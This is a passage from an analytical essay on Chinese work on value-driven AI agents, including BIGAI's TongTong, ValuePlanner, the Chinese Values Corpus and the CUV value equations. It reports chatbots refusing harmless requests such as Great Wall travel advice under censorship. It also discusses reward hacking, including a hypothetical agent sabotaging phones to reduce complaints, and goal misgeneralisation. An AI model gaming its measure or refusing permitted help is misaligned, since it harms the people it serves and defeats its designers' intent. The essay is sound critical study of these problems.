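The method lowers the quality of answers. R1 may stop reasoning step by step when a longer prompt contains a sensitive question, and DeepSeek once refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao. But Yu judged in 2024 that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. Even with these faults, a chatbot looks like a safer choice for a government than an architecture that no company yet sells to the public.

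### Writing values down for a language model

Everything so far concerns what a model says or refuses to do. CSET worried about an agent that pursues the Party's goals, and a model that declines to help with a petition is very different from one that tries to stop it. To bring a language model closer to such an agent, somebody would have to write down what it should value and then train it to act accordingly. Chinese researchers have begun to do both.

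The Chinese Values Corpus, described in *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), is the most literal attempt to write the values down. It comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is a separate body from BIGAI. The top two levels of its hierarchy are the three groups and twelve values of the official list. The third level has 50 more specific values, drawn from consultation with experts and from the literature, including a text by Xi Jinping. The next level has 257,609 short rules about what people should or shouldn't do.

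The rules have a more mixed origin than the hierarchy. Over a quarter of the initial collection came from two English-language datasets of everyday moral judgements, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. The team first removed near-duplicates with software that compares the meaning of sentences. It then had Qwen, Alibaba's language model, discard rules that were incomplete, unrelated to the core values or incompatible with the Chinese framework. This left 11% of the rules in one dataset and 34% in the other. Qwen extracted the rest of the collection from sources such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the People's Daily and the Party's study app. Forty people then checked a sample of 36,000 rules and found 204 contrary to the Chinese value system.

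Most of the rules concern the individual. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the English-language datasets, but another reason may be that a rule about honesty is much easier to write than one about national prosperity. Either way, an engineer who wanted a robot to promote prosperity would get relatively little help from the corpus.

The team tested models on 170 invented situations involving six sensitive themes, such as surrogacy and firearms. In each, the model chose between an option based on the corpus, an option based on one of the English-language datasets, and a distractor. The paper's overall averages don't match a simple average of its figures for the six themes, so the figures for single themes are a better guide. On politics, ByteDance's Doubao picked the corpus's option 86% of the time, DeepSeek 80%, GPT-4o and Llama 47% each, Claude 29% and Gemini 25%. Qwen picked it 39% of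 the time, although it was used to help build the corpus and to write the test. Five Chinese volunteers chose the corpus's option 86% of the time on average, with the lowest at 68%.

The largest test used dilemmas in which two of the corpus's rules conflict. The researchers generated 404,505 of these and gave 10,998 to 17 models, which disagreed on 7,191. Chinese models typically made the same choice as one another more than 80% of the time, while Claude 3 Sonnet and Codestral, a French model, agreed with them 69% to 76% of the time, a modest difference. Because both main options in each dilemma follow an approved rule, the results show which approved value a model puts first, but not whether it conforms. The official list doesn't say which value should come first.

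Wu and colleagues use the corpus to examine existing models and don't report training one on it. An older paper that Zhu Songchun co-wrote, *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tests whether language models act on a value that researchers simply state to them. It uses social value orientation, a scale from social psychology that measures how much weight someone gives to other people's welfare compared with their own. The researchers assigned five language models different positions on the scale and measured whether each model's choices fitted its position. The 2023 version of the paper calls this fit "value rationality", meaning the ability to make the decisions that best serve a given value.

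The five models drifted towards neutral values and were worse at holding pronounced ones. At the time, this was evidence against the shorter route, because a model that drifts back to neutral values is poorly suited to conveying any ideology. But the models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It is interesting mainly because a team that included BIGAI's director had tried giving values to ordinary language models, with no separate module, before the CUV paper came out.

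Training can go further than instructions. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an old idea in psychology, that a language will have words for all the values that matter to its speakers. The team, from Peking University's State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence, applied this idea to text written by language models. Software picked out the statements that expressed a value, named the value and removed duplicates. The researchers then scored 33 models, each under 21 prompts, and looked for values whose scores tended to rise and fall together.

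The researchers found five groups of values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. This list has little in common with the Party's. Equality and unity both fall under social responsibility, next to empathy and teamwork, but patriotism is not among the main values of any group. One would expect this difference, because the list comes from the models' own writing.

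The part of the paper most relevant to the state is a training method, which the authors use to test their list. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

E | x* − M(p, r) |

where p is a prompt and r is the model's reply. M(p, r) is a set of scores, one for each value, which another language model gives the reply, and x* is the set of scores the trainers want. E is the average over many prompts and replies. If x* gave unity a high score and thrill-seeking a low one, training would push the model towards replies that sounded united and cautious. According to the authors, aligning a model through their five groups worked better than using Shalom Schwartz's well-known list of human values.

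Ye and colleagues estimated the target x* from data on which answers people preferred. The method they adapted also lets trainers take the target from surveys or choose it themselves, and a ministry could do the same. A company could then score replies on the twelve official values, perhaps using the corpus to define them, and train a model to score highly on each. Neither team reports trying this. The resulting model would have a written target and no value module. But it would have learned to produce text that another language model rates highly, and it might behave quite differently when given tools and a task.

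## What value-driven agents have been built and what they can do

All three views of BIGAI depend on agents that can act on stated values, and Zhu's group and its university partners have built several. One of the earliest, from 2022, is a team of scouts in a browser game. One of the latest, from April 2026, does household chores on its own in a simulated home.

### Robot scouts that work out a commander's priorities

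*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022) describes a game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The aim was for the robots, which had no values of their own, to discover the commander's. Most of the team worked at UCLA, and Zhu was the last author.

The scouts have four goals on the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks. The commander's value function is a set of four percentages, one for each goal, that add up to 100. The researchers wrote seven value functions, including one in which a single goal dominates and one that values everything except gold, and gave each commander one as a mission. The scouts can't see the commander's value function, and they start by treating the four goals as equally important.

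In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. If the commander rejects a detour to pick up gold, the scouts infer that gold probably matters less than they thought. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. With three proposals, the commander has eight possible replies, and a helpful person would tend to choose the one that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. So the scouts also learn from the replies the commander didn't give.

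Yuan and colleagues contrast this approach with inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer values from behaviour. That method works out people's goals from recordings of them doing a task well, and it tends to need many recordings. A game with the scouts averaged 18 rounds of feedback, so it is a fair example of learning from small data.

The team split 135 participants into three equal groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a sentence about each route's main benefit, and the third saw a fuller explanation that covered the drawbacks and the scouts' changing estimate of the commander's priorities.

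According to Yuan and colleagues, the scouts in all three groups correctly ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance by a quarter of the way through the game. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the goals two at a time and gives 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for guessing. The scouts scored 0.2 with commanders who saw only routes, 0.4 with those who got brief explanations and 0.5 with those who got full ones. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs are in the right order, which is probably where the paper's 60% comes from. Guessing would get 50%. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 75%, which is respectable after a few yes-or-no answers.

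The explanations helped, though. Commanders gave more useful feedback when they knew why a scout wanted to go somewhere. They also estimated the scouts' current priorities by moving sliders, and those who got full explanations were the most accurate. Commanders who saw only the routes were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start. This supports Zhu's view that people work better with a machine when they can understand its motives.

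It supports his view of trust less well. Yuan and colleagues asked the commanders how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was, and found no significant difference between the groups. Knowing the scouts' priorities better and agreeing with them more did not make the commanders more trusting. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders had little reason for distrust, since the scouts always reached the destination. That may well be right, in which case the game was too safe to test the idea.

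The experiment is also weak evidence of how the scouts compare with other methods, because all three groups used the same learning method. The inference task was small, too. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts could choose among more possible plans than there are in chess, but the scouts had to learn only four numbers, which were the values of goals that the researchers had already listed.

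### The Tong Test

The scouts always had a commander, but Peng and colleagues proposed the Tong Test to examine what an agent does without one. A tester puts the agent in a simulated room, gives it no goal and watches. If the agent moves a cup from the edge of a table to somewhere safer, this counts as evidence that it values safety. Peng and colleagues also imagine a household machine that finds a hundred-dollar bill on the floor and might treat it as rubbish, and another that should not obey when a small child asks it for sharp scissors.

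The test grades values on five levels, which start with physiological and survival needs, go on to emotional and social values, and end with the values of a group. It also grades five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) on five levels each, based partly on the milestones of infant development. Each task gets a level on every scale it involves. Cleaning a table, for example, might need level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning. An agent's grade on each scale is the level of the hardest task it completes, so the result is six numbers.

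The value grade is difficult to separate from the others. An agent that leaves the cup where it is might not care about safety, but it might also not have noticed the cup or not know that cups fall. An agent that moves the cup might simply have learned to move cups. Peng and colleagues want the platform to generate new scenes for every test, which would make memorising harder. A tester would still need many scenes that require the same abilities but involve different values before attributing a failure to what the agent wanted.

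A single number for values also doesn't show how an agent chooses when two levels of value conflict, which most people would want to know. An agent could complete tasks at all five levels and still sacrifice one person's safety to please the group.

If an agent lacks one of the abilities, the platform is also supposed to supply it from a library of built-in models. A chatbot without a body could then take the test, but its grade would depend partly on the quality of those models, which would complicate comparisons with language models.

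Outside reactions were cautious. The NESS (2023) observed that the paper proposes features a general intelligence would have to demonstrate, but does not exactly lay out an operational test. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Mindplex (*The Tong test for AGI*) that standard environments and tests are useful as tools to play with, but not as "definitive measurement devices". He doesn't think general intelligence can be measured like temperature. Peng and colleagues reported no scores for any agent, so the test was still a design at that point.

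BIGAI has since built a simulation platform that supplies more of what the design needs. *TongSIM* (2025) describes its realistic physics, including fluids and cloth, and its benchmarks, which run from basic movement and perception to complex tasks and social cooperation. These benchmarks form a hierarchy of capabilities, so they cover the ability side of the Tong Test more obviously than the value side.

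### TongTong

BIGAI developed the Tong Test to evaluate TongTong and agents like her. The March 2025 *Science* feature, which BIGAI supported, describes her as a virtual Chinese girl who looks three or four years old and lives in a simulated world. It doesn't list her values or give her a score on the test.

It also mentions that researchers want to know what she is thinking and how she makes decisions. This is slightly odd, since her design is supposed to make her motives readable, but it may just be a journalist's way of introducing the test.

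BIGAI presented version 3.0 of TongTong on 29 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing. 何 (2026), in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, covered the launch for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, and the article's claims come from the institute's staff. Zhu said that three years of iteration had brought breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence. According to the report, "causality and value" drive TongTong, whereas data drives conventional AI, and her values and view of the world stay coherent over long conversations. She trains in an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed interiors and a city-sized outdoor area.

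The report puts TongTong at the mental level of a child of five or six. The age in the earlier feature describes how old she looks, so the two figures don't show that she grew up by two years in one. Age is also a loose measure of a machine's abilities. Fan Lifeng, a BIGAI researcher, said that TongTong can use a search engine to find books and videos and learn from them, which few five-year-olds could do alone.

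Wu Yu, an engineer at the institute, claimed that TongTong displays her whole reasoning process, so that people can explain and trace her decisions, and that this removes the root cause of the hallucinations (confident false statements) and contradictions common in large models. An agent built on BIGAI's principles could plausibly display its reasoning, but it doesn't follow that this removes the root cause of those errors, because an agent can reason transparently from a false belief. A record of the steps would help an engineer find where a mistake came in, but it wouldn't stop the agent from making it.

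She learns from the web, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' complaint that ChatGPT's data contains conflicting values, since a child who reads whatever a search engine returns would meet much the same mixture. Presumably her existing values are meant to filter what she reads, and an outsider could test whether they do by giving her persuasive material that contradicts them.

All of this is evidence of what BIGAI is trying to build and that it has a working demonstration, but it is weak evidence that TongTong's stated values cause her behavior. A language model with a fixed personality in its instructions can also sound consistent for a long time, so a useful test would compare TongTong with a chatbot instructed to play her.

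### An agent that keeps house

*Bridging Values and Behavior*, an April 2026 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua University, gives outsiders much more to check. It describes ValuePlanner, an agent that lives alone in a simulated home with 94 objects. The agent has no assigned task and must decide for itself whether to eat, tidy up, read or go to bed.

The agent's values come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic types of human motive, adapted to life in a flat.

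- They dropped power, tradition and universalism, because a single agent at home has nobody to dominate, no cultural community and no wider world to care for.
- They split security in two: looking after one's body, and keeping one's surroundings safe and predictable.
- They merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship, an active responsibility for the order and upkeep of the home.
- They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement.
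- They added enrichment, which means taking trouble over ordinary activities, such as tidying a room before relaxing in it.

Benevolence, in Schwartz's list, is care for other people. ValuePlanner's world contains no other people, so benevolence there means tasks like watering plants, repairing objects and wiping tables. None of the seven values involves dealing with another person, and most would belong at the lowest level of the CUV framework. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about either the machines Zhu hopes for, which would care about people, or the ones CSET fears, which would care about the Party.

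**The weights.** Each agent has a persona, which is a list of seven numbers that states how much it cares about each value. The researchers sampled five personas with the help of Schwartz's theory, including an Achiever, a Hedonist and a Steward. The agent's aim is to maximise

ΔV(τ) = Σ_t Σ_i w_i · ΔV_i,t

where τ is everything the agent does, w_i is the weight on value i, and ΔV_i,t is how much step t improves the agent's situation in terms of that value. The gains are supposed to be the same for everybody, and only the weights differ between personas.

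Suppose, with invented numbers, that cleaning the kitchen gains 5 points of stewardship and playing with a toy gains 6 points of hedonism. A persona that weights stewardship at 0.8 and hedonism at 0.2 would score cleaning at 4 and playing at 1.2, so it would clean. With the weights reversed, the scores would be 1 and 4.8, so it would play.

In the CUV paper, He and colleagues store an agent's priorities in a learned profile that nobody can read directly. In ValuePlanner, anyone can look up how much weight a persona gives to stewardship compared with pleasure. However, these weights never change. The Hedonist persona keeps the same priorities whatever happens during the day, and ValuePlanner has no procedure for acquiring a new value.

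The agent plans with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The model receives the weight and a one-paragraph description of each value, the agent's hunger and energy, and a complete list of facts about the home. It proposes a series of goals, each a state of the world, such as a certain cup being full. A second copy of the model then criticises the plan, checking whether another would gain more value, and the first copy revises it. They do this for four rounds.

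A conventional planning program called Fast Downward, which doesn't use a language model, then works out the steps. To fill the cup, it might have the agent walk to the cup, pick it up, go to the tap and turn it on. If a goal is impossible, the program finds no plan, which catches many of the language model's mistakes. After each completed goal, GPT-4.1 reviews the rest of the plan and may combine errands, for instance by having the agent fetch the milk while it is at the fridge.

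Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as self-driven, and it does set its own goals in the sense that nobody asks it to wipe the table. But its instructions to GPT-4.1 describe it as a value-driven agent whose goal is to plan for the greatest value gain. This is one very general instruction instead of the list of chores a household robot would have. Whether the agent has its own motives depends partly on the definition, and Zhu could fairly reply that people didn't choose their basic drives either.

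The researchers tested each of the five personas in two starting conditions, one rested and full, the other exhausted and hungry. They compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of running a language-model agent, all given the same descriptions of the seven values. ReAct chooses one goal at a time. Plan-and-Solve makes a plan once and sticks to it, and Reflexion does the same but repairs the plan when something fails. D2A samples three plans and picks the best. It is based on an agent that schedules its day around internal needs, apparently the desire-driven agent that Peking University's general AI laboratory publicised in April 2025.

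| Agent | Value gained | Match between behaviour and assigned values | Kinds of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner gained about 43% more value than the next best agent. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios and scores varied a lot between runs (the reported spread is 7.15 for ValuePlanner and 4.88 for D2A).

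The column on matching matters more for the dispute over BIGAI. A language model guessed the order of each agent's values from its actions alone, then compared the guess with the weights the agent had been given. ValuePlanner scored 0.80 and ReAct, the simplest of the five, scored 0.81. Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that ValuePlanner isn't cheating by chasing one easy value. That seems right, but the scores also mean that an ordinary language-model agent with the same list of values in its instructions followed them about as faithfully as ValuePlanner, whose advantage is that it got more done.

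Most of that advantage comes from the rounds of criticism. Without them ValuePlanner gained 12.42, barely more than Plan-and-Solve. Two rounds brought it to 14.61 and four to 17.08. Having a language model check its own plan would help with almost any goal, so this part of the result has little to do with values. Revising the plan after each completed goal reduced failed actions from 5.13% to 2.97%, but the agent gained slightly more value without this step (18.30). Zhang and colleagues argue that the revisions make the agent's day more coherent, with fewer pointless trips across the flat, and that the score doesn't measure this.

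The score comes from another OpenAI model, GPT-5, which rates each step from −10 to 10 on each of the seven values. The comparison probably favours ValuePlanner, because its critic has to assess plans by the same formula. It is still informative, since all the agents receive the written definitions that GPT-5 uses.

Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the scores against human judgement. Thirteen people compared pairs of days by different agents and judged which day served each value better, and their choices correlated strongly with the model's ratings. In a second study, people watched 16 of ValuePlanner's days and guessed the order of its values, and did much better than chance. Both studies were small, but they make it unlikely that the scores are arbitrary.

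Changing the weights gives the most direct evidence that they affect behaviour. From the same starting condition, the Hedonist spent its time on leisure and the Steward cleaned. An exhausted Achiever slept before working towards its goals, although it had the same weights as the rested one. The researchers also shifted weight between two values in steps of 0.1. With hedonism and stewardship, the agent gained more of one and less of the other. Stewardship and a safe environment, which tidying serves equally, rose together.

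ValuePlanner can reason only within a fixed set of rules about its world, a limitation acknowledged in its paper. It can't, for example, discover that a bowl also works as a lid and remember this for next time. Zhu and his colleagues want values to drive an agent to acquire new skills, but ValuePlanner's values only guide its choice among skills it already has.

### Zeng Yi's brain-inspired programme

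BIGAI took its value systems mainly from psychology and philosophy. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, instead uses computer models of how brains work to try to develop agents that help others out of something like empathy or altruism. CSET lists him as deputy director of the institute's centre for brain-inspired intelligence. The institute also helped to build the Chinese Values Corpus, so it is both writing rules for language models to follow and trying to develop motives that might make rules unnecessary.

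Zeng's part of the field was larger than BIGAI's from 2018 to 2022. In a collection of 850 Chinese papers from those years on what it considers precursors of general AI, CSET counted 152 from the Institute of Automation and 39 from BIGAI, which had opened only in late 2020. Zeng was one of ten authors with seven or more papers. The collection covered a dozen topics, from human-like recall to robotics, and only one included empathy and moral reasoning, so the counts measure the amount of research, not how well any altruistic agent behaved.

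If empathy did arise from a simulated brain, it would be explicit in a weaker sense than ValuePlanner's weights are. An engineer might know which circuit produced the concern for others, but would not find a number labelled "stewardship" to adjust.

### Distance from frontier systems

These agents can't be placed on a single scale with the most capable AI systems because their reported results don't overlap. Frontier models have recently solved unfamiliar games and research-level mathematics, as the scores quoted earlier show. TongTong's makers compare her with a child of five or six. ValuePlanner's reported results are all about running a home, and a high score in mathematics wouldn't prove that a model could do that.

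Still, ValuePlanner's problem is easy by current standards. The agent gets a full written list of everything in the home, so it never has to search for or recognise anything. It has 19 kinds of action, such as opening, wiping and eating, and no one else moves things around. Zhang and colleagues compare it only with other agents that run on language models, and GPT-4.1 was about a year old when the paper came out. A current model might well make better plans in the same home with only a good prompt, though this would need testing.

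ValuePlanner uses GPT-4.1 for its reasoning, so its makers could substitute a stronger language model without changing the value weights. An agent of this kind can be roughly as capable as the best model its makers can get, so value-driven agents built from frontier systems would not have to catch up with them.

This differs sharply from Zhu's account of language models as parrots. Zhang and colleagues, some of them at Zhu's institute, use the language model to reason about values because they consider abstract deliberation its strength. They use the older planning software to make up for the model's weakness in handling physical detail.

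Other work at BIGAI has also moved toward language models. The 2022 scouts used a purpose-built formula to estimate four numbers. In the later *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, household robots run on language models and learn people's preferences from feedback in context, which normally means adding the feedback to the model's input without retraining the model. BIGAI's list of 2026 publications includes a paper that Zhu co-wrote on training agents to use computer software from web tutorials. TongTong may also contain a language model, since the CUV framework allows one as a skill, though Wu's contrast between her and large models suggests that it wouldn't direct her behavior.

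The same list has a paper on how the tasks people set themselves differ from those language models generate. Three of its authors also worked on ValuePlanner. If language models tend to come up with different tasks from people, an agent that relies on one to turn its values into goals could show the same difference, even if it weighted its values exactly as a person does.

ValuePlanner's list of values and their weights are explicit, but the step from a value to a judgement about the world is not. The definition of stewardship, for example, is a short paragraph in English. GPT-4.1 infers what the paragraph implies for a particular dirty plate, and GPT-5 afterwards scores the washing-up. He and colleagues called the value outcome an unknown function that the agent would have to learn. For now, BIGAI's researchers use American language models instead of a learned function.

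## Does a separate value module make an agent's goals easier to set and keep

ValuePlanner let its developers change how an agent spent its day by changing seven numbers. Zhu hopes that this kind of control will let people trust machines, while Hannas and colleagues fear that it will let the Party command them. Both assume that a value written into an agent will shape what the agent does and keep shaping it. If they are wrong, the separate module matters much less to either side, and ordinary language models look like a stronger alternative.

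### One edit to a household agent

Suppose a household agent overhears a neighbour complaining about the local government. The agent can keep the complaint private or report it to an official. It has two values, privacy and social order, and scores each action from 0 to 1 on both. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Action | Privacy | Social order | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
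|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Report it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The first total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The agent keeps quiet when privacy has the larger weight. Swapping the two weights makes it report the neighbour, and the change takes a moment and needs no retraining.

The same edit applies to everything else the agent does. If it learns that a teenager in the house plans to skip school, telling nobody might score 0.8 on privacy and 0.4 on social order, while telling the parents scores 0.3 and 0.8. Under the old weights the agent says nothing (0.64 against 0.50), but under the new ones it tells the parents (0.60 against 0.56). Whoever swapped the weights may have been thinking only about political complaints.

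### Giving a named value its meaning

The edit worked because the agent already scored reporting at 0.8 for social order. An agent built on the framework of He and colleagues would have to learn that score from examples or experience. If it learned 0.5 instead, reporting would total 0.34 under the new weights and keeping quiet would still total 0.48, so the edit would fail.

An engineer could raise the weight on social order to 0.75, which would be just enough. But this would also distort decisions in which the agent had scored social order correctly. And if the agent scored reporting no higher than silence on social order, no choice of weights would make it report.

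An agent could learn 0.5 without anyone making a technical mistake, because some of the people labelling its examples might think that informing on neighbours keeps the peace and others that it breeds resentment.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what designers want and what they tell a machine to maximise. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 classification by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which divides such errors into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. Misweighting means giving the right considerations the wrong importance, and a value module makes this easy to correct. An ontological error means measuring the wrong thing, such as treating the number of complaints as the amount of disorder. A scope error means measuring the right thing over too small an area, such as order in one building when the agent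 is pushing the trouble into the next street. Changing the weights does not repair either of these last two errors.

The scores don't have to be perfect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a measure as misspecified when it fails to preserve the designers' order of preference. If the agent scored reporting at 0.75 for social order, the new weights would still favour reporting, by 0.49 to 0.48, but a score below about 0.73 would reverse the order. But the order would have to be right in every situation the agent might meet, and the designers will never have thought of most of them.

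Zhang and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem in ValuePlanner. Besides defining each value, they had to explain how to apply the definitions. The value of an action depends on the circumstances, so reading a book gives more enrichment if the agent has first turned on the light. Repeated actions score lower each time, since otherwise an agent devoted to stewardship might keep wiping a clean table. They also instruct the scoring model to give the same day the same score every time, though a language model may not always do so.

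If the makers replaced the language model that interprets these definitions with a newer one, the meaning of "stewardship" could shift slightly while its weight stayed the same. The change would probably be small for housework but larger for a value like social order, because Chinese and American models respond so differently to political requests.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that anyone can write human values down in this form. He imagines comparing products on 24 criteria, and argues that nobody could say precisely how elegant or safe a product is, whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether the scores should be added up. People also rely on many values without noticing them. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold because he valued wealth, and forgot that he also valued eating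 and hugging his family. Heylighen thinks language models have an advantage here, because they absorb unstated values along with knowledge from what people write.

This is a strong objection to a complete, hand-written list of values. It is weaker against ValuePlanner, which uses a language model's unstated understanding to interpret a short list. Heylighen also accepts that explicit calculation can work when the options are few and the criteria measurable. ValuePlanner's simulated flat comes close to meeting those conditions, unlike a neighbourhood with political arguments.

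He also mentions an alternative to adding up weighted scores. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby saw reaching a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits, and a value module could store limits too. If the household agent could never take an action that scored below 0.3 on privacy, it would not report the neighbour, whatever the weights. If a government also required every action to score at least 0.5 on social order, the agent would have to find an alternative to silence or reporting, such as talking to the neighbour. Such limits would be easier to keep than a balance of weights, but they would depend just as much on the scores.

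None of this is unique to BIGAI. In *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, Yang (2023) listed formalising and quantifying motivations among the significant challenges in designing AI and robots, and called value systems for open-ended situations an open research problem.

### Better agents and imperfect scores

If the designers measure social order by the number of complaints, a weak agent might report a few neighbours. A more capable one might work out that people complain less when they can't reach one another, and start interfering with their phones. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on the measure but badly on what the measure was meant to capture.

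According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents exploited flawed measures more effectively. Past a certain level of capability, the agents' performance on the true goal dropped sharply. BIGAI's simulated agents may be too limited to reveal faults that would matter in more capable ones.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version of this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective defined by outcomes will do worse than an agent acting at random. A random agent is useless but mostly harmless, because it isn't competent enough to do much damage. They say their results apply whether designers write the objective in code or train a system to learn it from data.

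They measure in bits how much information the designer gives the agent about what people really want, and conclude that a safe objective would need an impractically large number of bits. A value module's weights contain very few. Ranking all twelve core socialist values by importance selects one of about 479 million orderings, which takes about 29 bits, roughly as much as four typed characters. Nearly everything else the agent needs to know about these values would have to come from its scoring function.

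The theorem describes an agent that knows its surroundings thoroughly and finds the best possible plan, which is far from anything BIGAI has shown. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. That result supports Zhu's plan to gradually loosen the limits on an agent's capabilities more than it supports the idea that predefined values would make a very capable agent safe.

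The theorem as stated applies only to agents with a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover one whose objective people keep correcting. This would seem to favour the CUV framework, where values change with feedback. But a designer who wants an agent to keep a value would rather the value didn't change. The more firmly an agent holds a badly defined value, the more harm it can do.

Even an accurate score might not be enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues aims at odds with those its training objective encoded. A planner trained in buildings where reporting always ended quarrels might simply learn to report. It would appear to value social order until it reached a building where reporting started quarrels. There it would keep reporting out of habit, even though the module still contained the right value.

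### How values change in the CUV equations

He and colleagues treat the agent's architecture, skills and values as one state that changes over time:

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

The left side is the rate of change, and Evo is whatever rule governs it. They work through three simple rules but don't propose one for a real agent. An agent's priorities are among the parameters of C, so the same equation describes how they change.

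**The linear rule.** Here the rate of change is the state multiplied by a matrix, a grid of fixed numbers that says how strongly each part of the agent pushes on every other part:

d(C, U, V)/dt = A (C, U, V)

The state at time t is then e^(At) multiplied by the starting state. He and colleagues assume A is symmetric, which makes the algebra easy but seems implausible. Symmetry means that if a love of cooking improves someone's knife skills, better knife skills increase the love of cooking by exactly the same amount.

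The long-run result depends on A's eigenvalues, which are the growth rates of particular mixtures of skills and values. For a single value on its own, the solution is v_t = v_0 e^(λt), where λ is its growth rate. If λ is −0.1, a value that starts at 0.8 falls to about 0.29 after 10 units of time and almost to nothing after 50. If every eigenvalue is negative, all the skills and values converge to zero, whether the agent started with patriotism or privacy.

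He and colleagues present this as the case in which convergence is certain, but they do not discuss where the agent converges. They use "convergence" to mean only that change stops, so an agent can converge by losing every value. A designer could fix the equation by making the state drift towards a chosen target instead of zero, but then the target would determine the agent's final values.

Their reading of the other eigenvalues is partly wrong. They write that the system diverges if any real eigenvalue is zero or more. A positive eigenvalue does cause unlimited growth, unless the agent starts with none of that mixture, but a zero eigenvalue leaves its mixture unchanged. They also write that the system will be periodic if the real values are all zero and some are complex. This can't happen under their own assumption, because a real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. The mistake about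 zero matters more here, because a designer would want a zero eigenvalue for a value that should stay where it was set.

In the second case, diffusion, quantities spread between connected parts of a network, as heat spreads through metal. If the household agent's two weights, 0.4 and 0.6, were connected in the standard way, both would drift towards 0.5. The agent reports the neighbour only while the weight on social order is above about 0.57, so after a while it would go back to keeping quiet. He and colleagues prove a limit on the error from calculating this process in separate steps. This limit halves when the number of steps doubles, but it grows exponentially with the length of time, so distant forecasts would take a great many steps. They would also require knowledge of the network's connections.

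**The energy rule.** In the third case, a function F gives every possible agent a number called its energy, and the agent changes in whichever direction lowers F fastest, like a ball rolling downhill:

d(C, U, V)/dt = −∇F(C, U, V)

He and colleagues show that F never rises as the weights change, so whoever chooses F also chooses the low points where the weights can settle. For example, if w is the weight on social order and F is (w − 0.6)², the weight will settle at 0.6 wherever it starts, and the agent will report the neighbour. If somebody replaces F with (w − 0.4)², the weight will drift down to 0.4 and the agent will stop reporting, although nobody has edited the weight directly.

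The starting point can matter too. F = (w − 0.3)²(w − 0.7)² has valleys at 0.3 and 0.7, separated by a hill at 0.5, so an agent that starts at 0.55 will end up reporting and one that starts at 0.45 will end up keeping quiet. A single upsetting experience could push an agent over the hill. He and colleagues describe something similar when they call value feedback "fuzzy and variable" and model the resulting jumps. They prove that if two nearly identical agents start close to a certain kind of unstable balance, at least one will leave it. They see this as a way for agents to reach stable and meaningful values, but it also means that small differences in upbringing can lead to very different characters.

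They also prove that an agent starting near the lowest point will settle there, provided the slope doesn't flatten too quickly on the way down. They say it settles exponentially fast, but that is true for only some of the slopes their condition allows. In flatter valleys, an agent could take much longer.

Engineers use essentially the same energy rule to train a language model. In that case, F is the model's error on its training data, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it. A CUV agent that learned this way would therefore get its final values largely from training, as a language model does, and training it with a new F could undo what its designers first wrote.

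A designer can avoid drift by freezing the weights, as in ValuePlanner. That would keep a value in place, but it would also stop the agent's values from growing, and He and colleagues rely on that growth to make an agent learn new skills.

### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning can set a language model's values quickly, but sometimes gives it values nobody chose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four small and medium-sized models on two widely used collections of examples. At regular points in training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

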